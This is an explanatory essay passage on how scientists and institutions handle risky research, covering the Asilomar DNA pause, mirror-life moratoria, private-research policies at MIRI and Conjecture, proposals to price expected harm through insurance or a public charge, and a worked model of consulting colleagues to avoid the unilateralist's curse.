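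In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The scientists there agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The pause delayed some useful research by about eight months. If that research was worth 10 units of good a year, the delay lost nearly 7 units. The pause would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance of an accident doing 500 units of harm by more than 1.3 percentage points. The strict safety rules that the US government issued in 1976 caused further losses, though it relaxed them over the next few years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

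Szilard's attempt to keep the neutron measurements secret in 1939 failed because one team refused. The biologists asked for less, since their pause was temporary and nobody had to give up credit for a discovery. Scientists made most of the decisions at Asilomar, although the public would have shared the consequences of an accident. Leaving the decisions mostly to scientists probably made agreement easier, but it excluded many people who Bostrom and colleagues think might deserve a vote.

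### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, but living things mostly use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. In December 2024, 38 experts warned in the journal *Science* that the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might have little effect on a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might also fail to recognise it, so it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that the experts thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They wanted nobody to make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

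Some of the scientists who warned about mirror life gave up their own plans to create it. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say that they began working on a mirror cell around 2018. They describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom, but now think that research to develop mirror life should stop. This is a good example of conforming by sharing information, because experts in several fields examined the evidence together and some changed their minds. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who works on mirror molecules, supported caution but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

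The warning has since influenced governments and international bodies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* says international safeguards should be in place well before anyone can create such an organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, and that scientists met in Singapore in late September 2026 to discuss further rules.

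The strongest measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026). It bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including the creation of mirror organisms. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research in the US would require further legislation. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous research they carry out with other money, but the policy does not ban research by private companies that take no federal money.

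SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to know which studies the government will fund. Experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the policy could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. These criticisms mainly concern research on natural pathogens. Stopping work on a mirror bacterium itself would give up much less, because the 38 experts found that its foreseeable benefits were limited and that there were other ways to make useful mirror molecules.

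It is hard to decide where research on mirror molecules should stop. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, the opposite of the usual form, but some of the methods for making mirror molecules could also help someone build a mirror bacterium. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued for clear, narrow limits over sweeping global rules. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny as research gets closer to an organism that can reproduce. Narrow limits preserve more useful research, but they leave less time to react if someone takes the last steps quickly.

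That time may be shorter than the experts thought in 2024. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals. It could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations, but it was not a mirror cell, and the article doesn't count it as alive. The agreement won't really be tested until several laboratories can make a mirror bacterium and one of them wants to. AI researchers already face a harder problem, because many of them can do risky work now and their employers may profit from it.

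### Keeping research private

An organisation can also adopt a rule about publishing its own findings. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep its new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them, partly because ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Two years later it said that its main line of private research had largely failed. It has since put most of its effort into policy and public communication.

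In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company Leahy co-founded, published a policy that classified projects as secret, private or public. It still shared some interpretability research, including early work on sparse autoencoders, and later turned to designing AI systems whose reasoning people can follow.

Outsiders can't tell whether either policy prevented any harm, because they don't know what the organisations withheld. MIRI's research may have failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If each careful reader has a 5% chance of noticing a serious flaw, ten colleagues have a 40% chance of finding it, while 200 readers are almost certain to. Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit people and harder for funders to judge the work. On the other hand, a mistaken safety result that stays private can't mislead other developers.

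A policy of keeping research private gives limited protection against the unilateralist's curse, because any other team that makes the same discovery can publish it. It is most useful to an organisation that is well ahead of everyone else. Showing sensitive work to a few outside experts avoids some of the drawbacks of secrecy, although each additional reader could reveal it.

### Making risky research pay for its expected harm

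Researchers may underestimate harm even when they are trying to be careful. In notes to a podcast episode, 80,000 Hours summarises an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote *Pricing Externalities*. A researcher whose accident killed five people would feel terrible. One whose accident killed 500 million would feel worse, but couldn't feel 100 million times worse. Individual conscience therefore can't make researchers careful enough when the stakes are that high.

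Farquhar and colleagues propose putting a price on the risk. Their main example is a set of 2012 experiments that made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. A later study for the US government estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. The proposal does not require that subtraction. Specialists would estimate the expected harm in money, the researchers would include that amount in the cost of their project, and scientific reviewers would decide whether the project was worth its full cost.

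Suppose a $1 million project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the project's full cost is $11 million. If the researchers were charged for the expected damage, a safety measure that halved the risk would be worth up to $5 million to them.

One version of the proposal requires laboratories to buy insurance against accidents. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk, so they would have a reason to estimate it carefully and demand precautions. But governments would probably have to make laboratories liable even when nobody can prove negligence. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England because of poorly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show which party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the costs.

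No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so liability would need a cap, which would weaken the incentive. If the cap in the example were $10 billion, the fair premium would be only $100,000, or 1% of the expected damage. The market might also be too small to repay insurers for developing good models, and laboratories might hide minor accidents to keep their premiums down.

In the other version, a public body estimates the risk and collects a charge. The charge can cover the risk of deliberate misuse, where a court would struggle to connect an attack with the paper that made it possible. But the public body has no profit at stake, so political pressure could distort its estimates more easily. Either version adds paperwork and could push research into countries that don't charge for risk. Farquhar and colleagues suggest limiting the scheme to research with a small chance of a very large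 disaster, and setting one price for each broad type of work.

They wrote about biology but thought similar methods might work in other fields. Insurance would suit the AI cyber tests of 2026 fairly well, because both the companies responsible and the organisations they damaged could be identified. Applying it to capabilities spillover would be much harder, because a paper may shorten the time available to everyone by a few days and nobody can trace a particular loss to it. A public charge could in principle cover that harm, but only if people could agree on the size of the harm, which they still can't do for RLHF.

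The proposal also has different groups judge merit and harm. Scientists decide which projects have merit, specialists decide how risky the projects are, and elected governments have some say in how much the harm should cost.

### Advice on avoiding accidental harm

Most researchers have no risk assessor to ask. 80,000 Hours advises people in this position, and much of its advice concerns harms less obvious than accidents. A visible failure can damage the reputation of a whole field. A persuasive founder can take money and staff from better projects. Announcing a project may crowd out more capable people, as when a first-year medical student takes charge of an injured pedestrian and a passer-by therefore doesn't call an ambulance.

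Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In its first years, 80,000 Hours promoted taking a well-paid job in order to donate, because doing so was an easy way to get publicity. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, although it has repeatedly said otherwise.

It warns against pursuing a single goal too aggressively, since people will neglect whatever they aren't measuring. When British hospitals faced penalties for keeping patients waiting more than four hours, some asked ambulances to drive more slowly. A safety team that measured its success by citations could make a similar mistake by publishing things it should keep private.

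80,000 Hours also recommends working in a field for at least one to three years before leading a high-stakes project. Newcomers with an unusual idea should find out why more experienced people haven't tried it. The idea may fill a real gap, or others may have seen a flaw that isn't obvious from outside the field.

To avoid the curse, people should discuss a project with informed colleagues and try to agree on its value. If a "significant minority" still expects it to do significant harm, they should drop it. If others only think it will achieve little, they need not drop it, especially if those people haven't thought about it much.

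This distinction makes a large difference in the model of the curse. Suppose a researcher consults ten people whose errors are independent, and stops if at least three put the project's value below −1. The researcher then stops 95% of projects worth −1 and only about 0.1% of those worth +1. A researcher who stopped whenever any of the ten expected a negative result would abandon 82% of projects worth +1. The advice includes no threshold for a significant minority, and the best threshold depends on how bad the harm could be.

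80,000 Hours worries that people who are already cautious will take the advice most seriously, though they need it least. The advice could then discourage careful people from starting valuable projects and leave the field to those who ignore it.

### Proceed, consult or abstain

Suppose a researcher thinks a project will help, but expects some colleagues to disagree. Good and bad projects are equally common, and each person judges correctly 75% of the time. A good project does 10 units of good. The researcher can proceed anyway, abstain, or consult four colleagues and then proceed only if the combined evidence justifies it. The table gives the average value of each policy, excluding the time spent consulting.

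| Harm if the project is bad | Proceed | Consult four independent colleagues | Consult four colleagues who share one opinion | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 100 | −17.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −242.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

When the possible harm is 10, the researcher can proceed even if two of the four independent colleagues object, because the odds that the project is good are still 3 to 1. When the harm is 100, the odds must be better than 10 to 1, so at least three colleagues must agree. When the harm is 1,000, all four must agree.

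Proceeding makes sense when the possible harm is small and consulting would take a long time. In the first row, consulting independent colleagues adds only 1.5 units, so it isn't worthwhile if the delay loses more than that. Abstaining is best when the harm could be very large and the researcher can't get independent advice. If all four colleagues took their opinion from the same person, even their unanimous support doesn't justify a project that could do 100 units of harm.

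Consulting others reduces the curse but doesn't remove it when every team asks different people. Suppose ten teams could carry out the same bad project. If each follows its own judgment, there is a 94% chance that at least one goes ahead. If each first consults four colleagues of its own and requires three of them to agree, the chance falls to 12%. It would fall below 2% if all ten teams relied on the same panel of five and required at least four members to approve. But a single panel would also reject some good projects, and no other team could then correct the mistake.
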